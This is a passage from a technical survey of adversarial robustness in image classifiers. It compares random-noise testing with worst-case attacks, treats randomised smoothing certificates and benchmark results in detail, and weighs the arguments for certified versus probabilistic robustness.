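Suppose the original margin is 6 standard deviations, or 192·aε. A sum of this many independent terms is very close to normally distributed, so the probability that random noise eliminates the margin is about 10^−9. (A rigorous tail bound for uniform variables gives at most e^−18, or 1.5 × 10^−8.) The opponent needs to change each value by only 192/3,072 of ε, or one sixteenth. If ε is 8/255, that is half a brightness step. An ordinary image file can't store half a step, but changing half of the values by one full step has the same effect.

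| Original margin, in standard deviations of the noise | Failure probability under noise | Share of ε the opponent needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1/96 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1/48 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1/32 |
| 6 | 10^−9 | 1/16 |
| 12 | about 10^−33 | 1/8 |
| 96 | 0 | all of it |

A certificate for the whole region needs a margin above 96 standard deviations. But a classifier with a margin of 7 standard deviations would almost certainly succeed on all of a billion random draws, so this test can't distinguish it from a certifiable one.

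In this example, the failing inputs fill everything on one side of a flat boundary close to the image. Noise rarely reaches them because its effects on the margin mostly cancel, so a typical draw moves the image far parallel to the boundary but hardly at all towards it. Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples sit in small pockets that noise rarely hits, but this example has no such pockets.

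The previous result assumes equal weights. In general, the ratio is √3 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. If a single input has nonzero weight, the ratio is only √3, regardless of the number of inputs. A margin of half the worst-case shift then fails a quarter of the time. A large L∞ gap therefore requires a margin that depends on many inputs.

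### Random directions in the L2 norm

In the L2 norm, the shortest adversarial perturbation goes straight to the decision boundary. When the input dimension d is large, a random perturbation is almost perpendicular to that path, and only about 1/√d of its length lies along it. A random perturbation therefore has to be roughly √d times as long to reach the boundary.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that, for affine classifiers, the distance to the boundary along a random line through the input is, with high probability, √d times the shortest distance, up to constants that do not depend on d. The constants are loose for a single line. For a flat boundary and d = 3,072, √d is about 55, and along half of all random lines the boundary is more than about 82 times the shortest distance away. Unlike the L∞ gap, this gap doesn't depend on how the weights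 are spread across coordinates, because all directions are equally likely.

They also studied perturbations that are partly random and partly adversarial, in which an opponent can freely combine m randomly chosen directions. The shortest successful perturbation is then about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one in any direction. When m is 1% of d, or about 31 directions for a CIFAR-10 image, the factor is only 10, so even a limited choice of directions helps the opponent a great deal.

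For a neural network, the result also requires a boundary that doesn't curve too sharply, and this condition gets stricter as m gets smaller. Fawzi and colleagues tested the √(d/m) rule on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. For values of m between a quarter and a hundredth of d, the average result was within 10% of the prediction, which is strong support for the mixed case. The results table omits single random lines, for which the boundary has to be flattest, and the evidence on curvature comes from two-dimensional slices through the boundary. In a less formal demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues built the allowed directions from shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". A combination too faint to see made a network label a picture a pineapple.

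### From errors in noise to nearby errors

One can also ask the question in reverse: if noise causes errors with probability p, how close must an error be? Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, begin with a linear classifier and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ per input value. The L2 distance from the original image to the nearest error is then exactly

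σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − p),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.1 and p = 1%, the distance is 0.23. This formula doesn't contain the number of inputs, but the length of the noise does depend on it. A typical draw has length σ√d, which is 0.17 for three inputs and 5.54 for 3,072. In the second case, the nearest error is about 24 times closer than a typical noisy image.

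A weaker statement holds for classifiers in general. If the error probability p under Gaussian noise is below one half, at least half of the noisy points lie within σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − p) of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) uses as its main tool. By this inequality, if a set has probability Φ(a) under the noise, the points within distance ησ of it have a total probability of at least Φ(a + η). For the set of errors, a = −Φ⁻¹(1 − p), so choosing η = Φ⁻¹(1 − p) gives a probability of at least Φ(0), or one half.

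| Error rate p under noise with σ = 0.1 | At least half of the noisy points are within |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 10^−6 | 0.48 |
| 10^−9 | 0.60 |

Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion raises this limit only from 0.23 to 0.60. The error rate would have to be below 10^−23 for half of the noisy images to be at least 1 away from every error.

This theorem applies to the noisy images, not to the original image. For example, a classifier could be right within a distance of 5.71 of the original image and wrong everywhere beyond it. With σ = 0.1 and 3,072 inputs, about 1% of noisy images would land beyond that distance. Half of the noisy images would be within about 0.17 of an error, which satisfies the theorem, but the original image would be 5.71 away from one. A measured error rate in noise therefore can't prove that the original image has a close counterexample,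 and a low rate can't rule one out.

Estimating the distance from the original image to the nearest error using the error rate under noise requires an assumption about the decision boundary. Ford and colleagues checked whether real networks resemble the linear case. For each test image, they found the noise level that causes errors 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard iterative attack. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to the nearest error they found was close to the linear prediction. The largest departure was in an adversarially trained network, where errors were further away than predicted.

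The linear formula is only approximate for single images. An ImageNet network labelled a panda as a miniature poodle in 0.1% of noise draws at σ = 0.08. From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. Another attack, which could target any wrong class, found an error at only 0.024, less than a thousandth of the length of the noise.

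### Classifiers that look stable

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, call this combination the "paradox of apparent stability". They place an image at L2 distance t from a flat boundary and draw noise uniformly from a ball of radius s around it. For s at least as large as t, the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

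½·(1 − t²/s²)^(d/2).

For 3,072 inputs, this is about 3 × 10^−28 when the noise radius is five times that of the smallest attack, and about 10^−7 when it is ten times.

They then tested real networks. For three datasets, they trained a separate small convolutional network on each pair of classes, and for ImageNet they used two standard pre-trained networks. They attacked the images, and for each one that the attack broke, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball several times larger than the attack's perturbation. An image counts as broken by noise if any of the 2,000 draws changes its label. The table gives their results on test images, with the noise columns as shares of the images that the attack broke:

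| Dataset | Inputs | Broken by attack | By noise, 2 times the radius | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 784 | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.07% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

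Even 2,000 attempts with noise twice the attack's size almost never produce an error. In a talk on this work, *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?*, Sutton (2024) showed a cat picture that the network got wrong in only 83 of 2,000 draws, although the noise changed values by as much as 1.6, more than the whole brightness range of 1.

However, the larger noise causes errors on far more images than the formula predicts. At ten times the radius, a flat boundary should produce an error within 2,000 draws for at most about 0.02% of CIFAR-10 images, but the experiment found errors for 40.57%. The boundaries may curve towards the images, or the attack may have missed the smallest perturbation. If the attack's perturbations were typically 1.6 times longer than necessary, that alone would explain the 40.57%. The experiment therefore confirms that the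 gap exists, but does not confirm its predicted size.

Sutton and colleagues also show that a very accurate classifier can have this weakness at nearly every input. Suppose two classes are each spread uniformly over a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, with centres 0.2 apart. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to the flat slice through its centre, so a flat boundary halfway between the centres misclassifies at most about one point in ten million, even though the balls would overlap almost completely in two dimensions. The boundary also runs within about 0.1 of almost every point. An opponent allowed a perturbation of length 0.2 can therefore change the label of all but about one point in ten million, while random perturbations from a ball of that radius cause an error at most about twice in 100,000 draws.

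The paradox disappears if the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero fast enough as the number of input dimensions grows, because the chance that random noise causes an error then stays constant. In the linear example, with a margin of one standard deviation, noise causes an error 16% of the time whether the input has 3,072 dimensions or a million.

The effect of dimension therefore depends on what stays fixed. If the noise keeps the same L2 length as inputs are added, less of it points towards the boundary, and the failure probability falls exponentially. If each pixel keeps the same amount of noise, the total length grows with √d, and the failure probability stays the same for a flat boundary at a fixed L2 distance, but the noise gets longer relative to the distance to the nearest error. Sutton and colleagues warn about noise with a fixed L∞ size because their exponential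 bound assumes a fixed L2 size.

### Whether high dimension makes counterexamples inevitable

These results explain why noise misses counterexamples, but they don't show that every classifier must have them. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews theorems on when adversarial examples are unavoidable. Even a perfect classifier has them if the inputs spread over a high-dimensional cube and no class is too concentrated in one part of it. They may be avoidable if each class occupies a tiny part of the space whose volume shrinks exponentially as the input dimension grows.

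Real photographs probably occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, since almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like static. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, therefore presents the theorems about evenly spread data as a warning about geometry, and as unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by themselves.

There is some evidence that robust networks benefit from this. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates the effective dimension of the region that a network associates with a class. Among a selection of ImageNet models, those with higher accuracy under L∞ attacks had lower-dimensional regions. This is a correlation among existing models, so it doesn't show that reducing this dimension would make a network robust. But it suggests that the number of pixels alone doesn't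 determine how robust a network is, and that training can affect it.

### Training on noise and training on attacks

PRBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, compares how training affects the two kinds of robustness. It covers 229 models, spanning 13 training methods, ten architectures and seven datasets. For each model, it reports the share of all test images classified correctly, both unaltered and under several attacks.

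For noise, it draws 100 random perturbations of each image and computes two scores over the images that the network originally classifies correctly. The first is the average share of draws that keep the correct label. The second is the share of images that pass at a given tolerance ρ. With 100 draws, the second score is imprecise when ρ is small. At ρ = 1%, an image passes if at most one draw fails, so an image with a true violation probability of 2% still passes about 40% of the time.

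The table shows results for ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniform, and the radius of 0.03 is 8/255, rounded. CVaR training lowers the average loss over the worst random draws. The hybrid method attacks each image several times and trains on the counterexample with the largest failing region around it.

| Training | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Noise, radius 0.03 | Noise, radius 0.12 | Seconds per pass through the data |
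|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 61 |
| PGD attacks | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 30 |
| Hybrid | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 160 |

Training on noise makes the network more stable under noise but doesn't protect it against AutoAttack, while training on attacks improves robustness to both. Zhang and colleagues conclude that probabilistic robustness generally comes "for free" with adversarial training, but that training for probabilistic robustness doesn't generally bring adversarial robustness. They found the same pattern under Gaussian and Laplace noise. The pattern also appears in larger models. An ordinarily trained vision transformer with 307 million weights kept 99.3% of its correct predictions under noise of radius 0.03 but scored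 0.0% under AutoAttack.

The linear example makes both claims plausible. If a classifier with equal weights could only just withstand every perturbation up to 8/255, its margin would be 96 standard deviations of noise of that size, and such noise would never break it. Only much stronger noise would require a margin that large. Even with noise of radius 1.5, which exceeds the whole brightness range, the classifier would fail only 2.3% of the time. Training with noise of radius 0.03 therefore puts little pressure on a network to develop such a margin.

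The CVaR network also shows that a weak attack can overstate robustness. Its accuracy was 33.45% against PGD with 20 steps but 0.0% against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which is also standard.

Adversarial training narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The PGD-trained network classifies 83.83% of the images correctly and 46.34% under AutoAttack, so the attack finds a counterexample for about 45% of the network's correct predictions. Random noise of radius 0.03 changes only 0.37% of those predictions.

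The PGD-trained network's robustness to noise comes with a loss of 11 points of ordinary accuracy. The noise scores don't reflect this loss because they leave out the images that a network gets wrong without noise. If those images stay wrong under noise, the ordinary network is right on 92.6% of all noisy test images at radius 0.03, the noise-trained one on 93.3%, and the PGD-trained one on only 83.5%. At radius 0.12, the PGD-trained network does best, with 79.5%, compared with 66.4% for the noise-trained network and 44.6% for the ordinary one. For weak noise, then, a user who cares about correct answers is better off without adversarial training.

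The choice of denominator also explains why PRBench appears to contradict Robey and colleagues, who proposed CVaR training. At a tolerance of 1%, they reported 88.55% for CVaR and 82.32% for PGD training, while PRBench reports 92.56% for CVaR and 98.01% for PGD. Robey and colleagues count every test image, but PRBench leaves out misclassified ones. Converting the PRBench scores to all test images gives about 83.2% for CVaR and 82.2% for PGD, which puts CVaR ahead again. Zhang and colleagues call the inclusion of misclassified images a potential inconsistency and cite another paper's view that the robustness of such an image "should be 0". But a score of 0 would keep the image in the denominator and count it as a failure.

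PRBench isn't consistent about this. For the PGD-trained network at radius 0.03, it lists a gap of 11.4 points between the noise scores on training and test images. Since the test score is 99.63%, the training score would have to be 111%. The gaps must therefore use a different denominator, probably all images, in which case they partly reflect ordinary accuracy. This weakens the benchmark's evidence that noise training carries over better to new images.

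Robey and colleagues give a theoretical reason why requiring robustness to most perturbations can reduce accuracy so little. They consider two classes with Gaussian distributions and perturbations from an L2 ball of radius ε. A point must be at least ε from the decision boundary to withstand every perturbation, but in 3,072 dimensions it needs to be only about 0.042·ε away to withstand 99% of them. Suppose the classes are equally common, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres that are each 2 from the boundary. The best classifier then misclassifies 2.3% of unaltered points. If ε = 1, the share of points that are misclassified or not robust enough is 2.5% under the 99% requirement and 15.9% when points must withstand every perturbation. As the dimension d grows, the extra error from the 99% requirement shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, while the extra error from full robustness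 doesn't shrink.

In other experiments, noise was also a poor substitute for attacks in training, though how poor varied. Sutton and colleagues found that training with large random perturbations hardly reduced the share of images an attack could break, and greatly reduced accuracy. Ford and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise moderately improved robustness to small perturbations, but adversarial training worked better. These results are compatible with the zeros in PRBench, since a network can withstand slightly larger attacks than before and still fail against every attack of size 8/255.

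Testing in noise can still help expose a bad defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had seemed to work only because they made gradients useless to an attacker. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so this test, which takes little compute, would have raised suspicion early. The test isn't conclusive, because they also found an adversarially trained MNIST network that withstood small attacks better without becoming more accurate in noise.

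Whether adversarial training brings probabilistic robustness also depends on the kind of random change. PRBench adds independent noise to every pixel. In the PRoA experiments described earlier, an adversarially trained network was less stable than an ordinary one under rotations, shifts and colour changes. Ford and colleagues found something similar for fog and contrast. Under the most severe contrast change, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary one.

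## Randomised smoothing: random noise used to prove a hard guarantee

A network's stability under random noise proves little about how it behaves under attack, because random samples rarely include the nearby inputs it misclassifies. Randomised smoothing gets a worst-case guarantee from random noise by building a new classifier, which takes a vote among the network's predictions for many noisy copies of the image. A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much.

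### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to predict when every input value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + noise) = c).

Let pA be the probability of the winning class and pB that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same answer at every point within L2 distance

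R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it also covers networks that are far too large for DeepPoly or branch and bound. Earlier work had proved similar guarantees with smaller radii.

The proof is based on the worst possible base classifier, f. Suppose an opponent shifts the image x by δ, and all we know about f is that it predicts class A with probability pA when the noise is centred on x. The worst f that fits this description predicts A as rarely as possible when the noise is centred on x + δ. The shift makes noisy images on the far side, in the direction of δ, more likely and those on the near side less likely, so the worst f predicts A only on the near side, up to a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. This region is called a half-space.

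For this classifier the boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x, and the probability of A after the shift is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 length of δ. The runner-up's worst case is a half-space on the far side, and its probability rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). Class A stays ahead as long as ‖δ‖ is below R. No larger radius follows from pA and pB alone, because the half-space classifier really does change its answer just beyond R.

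Ford and colleagues used almost the same formula to estimate the distance to the nearest error, but it was only an approximation for a neural network. The formula gives a proven lower bound for the smoothed classifier, because a flat boundary is the worst case there.

In the running example with c = 2, the base network predicts A everywhere within L2 distance 1 of the origin, until the tie at (1, 0). When Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 is added at the origin, the base network predicts A about 97.5% of the time, which gives the smoothed classifier a certified radius of 0.98. The smoothed prediction changes at a distance of about 0.99, slightly before the base network's does.

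The smoothed classifier can also be more robust than the base network. Suppose the base network predicts A everywhere except in a region that includes a point at distance 0.01 from the input, and noise with σ = 0.5 lands in that region once in a million draws. No sound certifier can certify the base network at radius 0.02, but the smoothed classifier has a radius of at least 2.37 because the region has almost no effect on the vote.

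### From votes to a radius

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a real network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a binomial lower bound on pA from this count, with an error probability of 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

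The second step uses new samples because the winning class's share of the first vote is likely to overstate its true probability. The procedure bounds the runner-up's probability pB above by 1 − pA, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(pA). If σ = 0.5 and the lower bound on pA is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this simplification fails when no class has a majority. With probabilities of 0.45 and 0.2 for the top two classes, the full formula gives a radius of 0.36σ, while the simplified one gives none.

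The number of samples also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on pA is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius is 3.8σ, the largest that this many samples can certify. A radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ about 24 million. Cohen and colleagues decided against multilevel splitting because it seemed to lack a formal guarantee.

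### What kind of claim this is

Suppose 99,100 of the 100,000 noisy copies get the label "cat", and that the base network also labels the original image a cat. The binomial lower bound on pA is then about 0.99. The same samples support two different claims, which the table compares with a DeepPoly certificate:

| | DeepPoly certificate | Randomised smoothing | Bound on the violation probability |
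|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | The network | The smoothed classifier | The network |
| Claim | No perturbation in the region changes the prediction | No perturbation shorter than 1.16 changes the prediction | At most 1% of random perturbations change the prediction |
| Perturbations covered | A region chosen beforehand | An L2 ball whose radius comes from the votes | Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 |
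| One isolated counterexample in the network | Makes a certificate impossible | Barely affects the radius | Barely affects the bound |
| Meaning of "99.9% confidence" | Does not apply | The sampling gives a false certificate in at most 0.1% of runs | The sampling gives a false bound in at most 0.1% of runs |
| What the method needs | The network's weights | The ability to run the network | The ability to run the network |

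Smoothing therefore gives a hard guarantee in the same sense as DeepPoly. If the bound on pA is right, no perturbation in the ball changes the smoothed classifier's prediction, not even one chosen by an opponent. So Zhao groups smoothing with methods that look for a safe radius rather than with probabilistic robustness, even though it uses random perturbations.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so someone who certifies it and then deploys the base network to save time has no guarantee.

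*LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a deterministic alternative, argues that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes significantly more samples. Whether 0.1% is too high depends on the application, but the claim about samples is overstated. When the votes are unanimous, cutting the error probability from 0.1% to 0.0001% only doubles the number of samples needed for the same radius. With 100,000 samples, the same cut reduces the largest possible radius from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

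Predictions also depend on chance, because each one requires a new vote. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains if the vote is too close, which keeps the probability of returning a class other than g(x) below a chosen level. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 votes per image and on 1% when it used 10,000. Without violating the certificate, an attacker can use a perturbation slightly shorter than R to bring the vote close to a tie, so that the system abstains most of the time.

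### Choosing the noise level

For a given pA, the radius is proportional to σ, but more noise also makes images harder to recognise. An ordinary network is not trained on such noisy images, so its votes are split among classes and the radius is small. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base network on noisy images. Denoised smoothing instead runs each noisy copy through a denoiser and then through an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies, because the denoiser and classifier together can be taken as f.

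Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured the effect of the noise level on CIFAR-10. The first three rows of the table use one noise level for every image, and the last uses their own method. The columns give certified accuracy at different L2 radii, with 10,000 samples per image:

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 35.30% | 0% | 0% |
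| 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 38.20% | 19.54% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 25.16% | 14.49% | 4.89% |
| Chosen for each image | 70.53% | 45.27% | 34.15% | 17.84% | 6.65% |

The zeros occur because the certified radius cannot exceed 3.2σ with 10,000 samples. With σ = 0.25, no image can have a certified radius above 0.8, however stable the network is.

Sun and colleagues use a second smoothed classifier to pick σ for each image. Their theorem requires σ to stay constant throughout the certified ball, so the final radius is the smaller of the radius within which σ can't change and the radius within which the label can't change. They also checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. At radii up to 1.25 in the table, some fixed noise level does better than their method, but no single fixed level does well at both small and large radii.

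Too much noise can also change the prediction. Suppose the base classifier predicts A in a strip extending 1 unit to either side of the image, and B everywhere else. With exact probabilities, the certified radius is 0.85 for σ = 0.5 and 0.48 for σ = 1. At σ = 1.5, more than half of the noisy copies land outside the strip, so the smoothed classifier predicts B. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes how smoothing shrinks decision regions in this way. The effect is worst for classes that occupy narrow regions.

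### Certified accuracies since 2019

Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet attracted attention because no other certified defence worked at that scale. An L2 radius of 1 allows a change of 255 brightness steps in one pixel, or of 8 steps in each of 1,000 pixels. The table compares their certified accuracies with results from 2025:

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
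| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

The first three rows use the best noise level for each radius, so no single classifier achieves a whole row, while the last row describes one classifier. (Cohen and colleagues list σ = 0.5 for their result at radius 2, which must be a slip, because 100,000 samples at that noise level can't certify more than 1.91.)

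Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, train one network to represent clean and noisy versions of an image similarly, so that it needs no separate denoiser. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, keep the denoiser but search for noise that it handles badly and add the resulting images to the classifier's training data.

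Hedayatnia and colleagues' ImageNet figures are the highest in the table, but they come from only 100 images, so the sampling error alone on a figure of 74% is almost nine points either way. Lei and colleagues tested 500 images, which reduces it to about four points. The results are closer on CIFAR-10, where both groups tested 500 images. At radius 0.5, Lei and colleagues certified 61.4% of images and Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8%. At radius 1.0, the figures were 39.2% and 46.6% respectively. The 2019 figures were 43% at radius 0.5 and 22% at radius 1.0.

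Some papers also report the average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. For example, a classifier that calls every MNIST digit a 1 is right about a tenth of the time, and its votes are always unanimous. With σ = 10 and 10,000 samples, its average radius is about 3.2, higher than the 2.886 that Hedayatnia and colleagues report as a record for that dataset with σ = 1. Certified accuracy at a stated radius doesn't have this problem.

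### Weak guarantees in the L∞ norm

An L2 ball of radius R contains the L∞ ball of radius R/√d, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.5 therefore covers an L∞ radius of 2.3/255. Smoothing's certified accuracies of 61% to 63% at that L2 radius are comparable with the 66.04% that α,β-CROWN certified for the CNN-7 network at an L∞ radius of 2/255, although the L2 ball also contains many perturbations outside the L∞ ball.

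At 8/255, smoothing does much worse. Covering that box takes an L2 radius of 1.74, and Sun and colleagues' method certified only 8.83% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.75. The CNN-7 network trained for 8/255 reached 35.49%. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, even an L2 radius of 1 covers less than one brightness step per value.

Other kinds of noise don't remove this obstacle. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove that for a wide class of noise distributions the largest certifiable L∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so these distributions can do no better than Gaussian noise as d grows. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) show that guaranteeing a fixed L∞ radius for every base classifier requires the noise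 on almost every pixel to grow in proportion to √d, until it obscures the image.

These results have two limits. They apply to methods that use only how often the base classifier gives each answer, and *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) suggests that using more information about the classifier could give better certificates. Larger images can also tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues note, because neighbouring pixels show nearly the same thing. If doubling an image's width and height allows twice the noise, the L2 radius and √d both double, so the L∞ radius stays the same.

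### The cost of a certificate

In 2019, certifying one image with 100,000 samples took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. Hardware has become faster since then, but the base classifiers have also grown. Lei and colleagues measured 52 minutes per ImageNet image for a method that removes noise from each sample in several steps. Their own smaller network took 6 seconds with 10,000 samples.

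Two methods from 2026 try to avoid most of the sampling, and both change what the certificate means. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) approximate the network near the image by a linear function, estimate how noise would spread its scores, and sample from that estimated distribution instead of running the network again. They report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices and describe the guarantee as intact. But their binomial bound covers only the error from sampling the approximation. If the approximation overestimates pA, the radius can be too large, and more samples won't correct it.

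In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) give up the guarantee for each image and replace the certificate with a test that needs only one run of the network. Tuning the test on a set of unlabelled images ensures that, on average over future images, an opponent can change the prediction and still pass the test at most 5% of the time.

On ImageNet, at the small L2 radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70.06% of images with 1,950 runs each, and the faster test accepted 56.11%. Both also needed 50 runs to choose the label, so the faster test reduced the total number of runs by a factor of 39. The 5% limit is a share of all images, including rejected ones, so an opponent could have changed up to about 9% of the accepted predictions. Zargarbashi and colleagues also tried using the full certificate only when the faster test rejects an image.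 This raised the share of accepted images to 72.35%, but it still took an average of 779 runs per image and provides only the weaker guarantee.

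## Arguments for each measure

The better measure depends on what changes the input and how serious a failure would be. Defenders of certificates usually have an attacker in mind, while defenders of violation probabilities tend to think of noise, weather and worn sensors.

### The case for certificates

The security argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- An opponent may choose the input.
- No distribution binds the opponent, who can pick the worst input in the region as easily as a typical one.
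- So the failing inputs can do their full damage however small a share of the region they fill.

The second premise holds only if the attacker acts after the defender. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that an attacker whose method ignores the defender's model produces inputs from some distribution, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. This doesn't work against an attacker who adapts to the finished network.

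The conclusion also requires that the opponent can find a failing input. In the linear example with 3,072 input dimensions, random noise causes a failure only about once in a billion draws, yet an opponent can find a failing input directly by following the gradient. A set of failing inputs could be both tiny and hard to find, but nobody has a general way to prove that for a trained network, so a defender can't rely on it.

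Gilmer and colleagues' main objection is that real attackers don't stay inside small norm balls. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen. A spammer can write a message from scratch, as long as it delivers the advertisement. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make imperceptible changes, and found no compelling example. Yet well over fifty defence papers had assumed an attacker who makes a small change to a randomly chosen input.

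Their best-known example is the stop sign. Many papers describe an attacker who subtly alters a sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs even without an attacker.

This is a good objection to small norm balls, but it applies equally to a violation probability computed over the same ball, because that probability also ignores inputs outside the ball. Certifiers can handle other regions, such as a range of rotation angles or of aircraft speeds. They can't handle "every picture that still shows a stop sign", because nobody can define that set mathematically. A certificate therefore rules out only some attacks, and it is worth little if the others are easy to carry out.

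Many systems also face no adversary. Mangal, Nori and Orso argue that it may be acceptable for such systems to fail on highly unlikely inputs, so requiring correct behaviour on every nearby input is too strict. Robey and colleagues add that training against the worst case overcompensates for rare events.

Certificates have an advantage because they don't depend on how the noise is distributed, as long as it stays within the region. Also, a failure probability that seems negligible for one input may not be negligible over years of use.

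### Small probabilities over many trials

If each trial fails independently with probability V, the chance of at least one failure in n trials is 1 − (1 − V)^n. For V equal to one in a million:

| Trials | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

A camera that records 30 frames per second takes a million frames in a little over nine hours. To keep the chance of any failure in those million frames below 1%, V can be at most about one in 100 million. Confirming that with 95% confidence by plain sampling requires around 300 million draws without a failure.

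Consecutive frames are not independent. Suppose failures always come in runs of 1,000 frames, with an average rate of one failed frame in a million. The chance of any failure in a million frames is then about 0.1%, compared with 63% if frames failed independently at the same rate, but each failure lasts for more than half a minute.

Correlated errors also weaken safeguards that rely on repeated readings. For example, a car might react only when three frames in a row agree, using a network that misreads 1% of frames. If the errors are independent, the network misreads all three frames about once in a million attempts. If a smear on the lens causes all the errors, that rate can be as high as 1%. The violation probability for a single frame is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

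An attacker can deliberately cause correlated failures. After finding one failing input in a million random tries, the attacker can reuse it on every copy of the network.

### The case for probabilistic robustness

The argument on the other side has three premises:

- Perfect robustness is often unattainable.
- When a network isn't perfectly robust, a bare "no" doesn't show how bad it is.
- Safety engineers already accept small failure rates.

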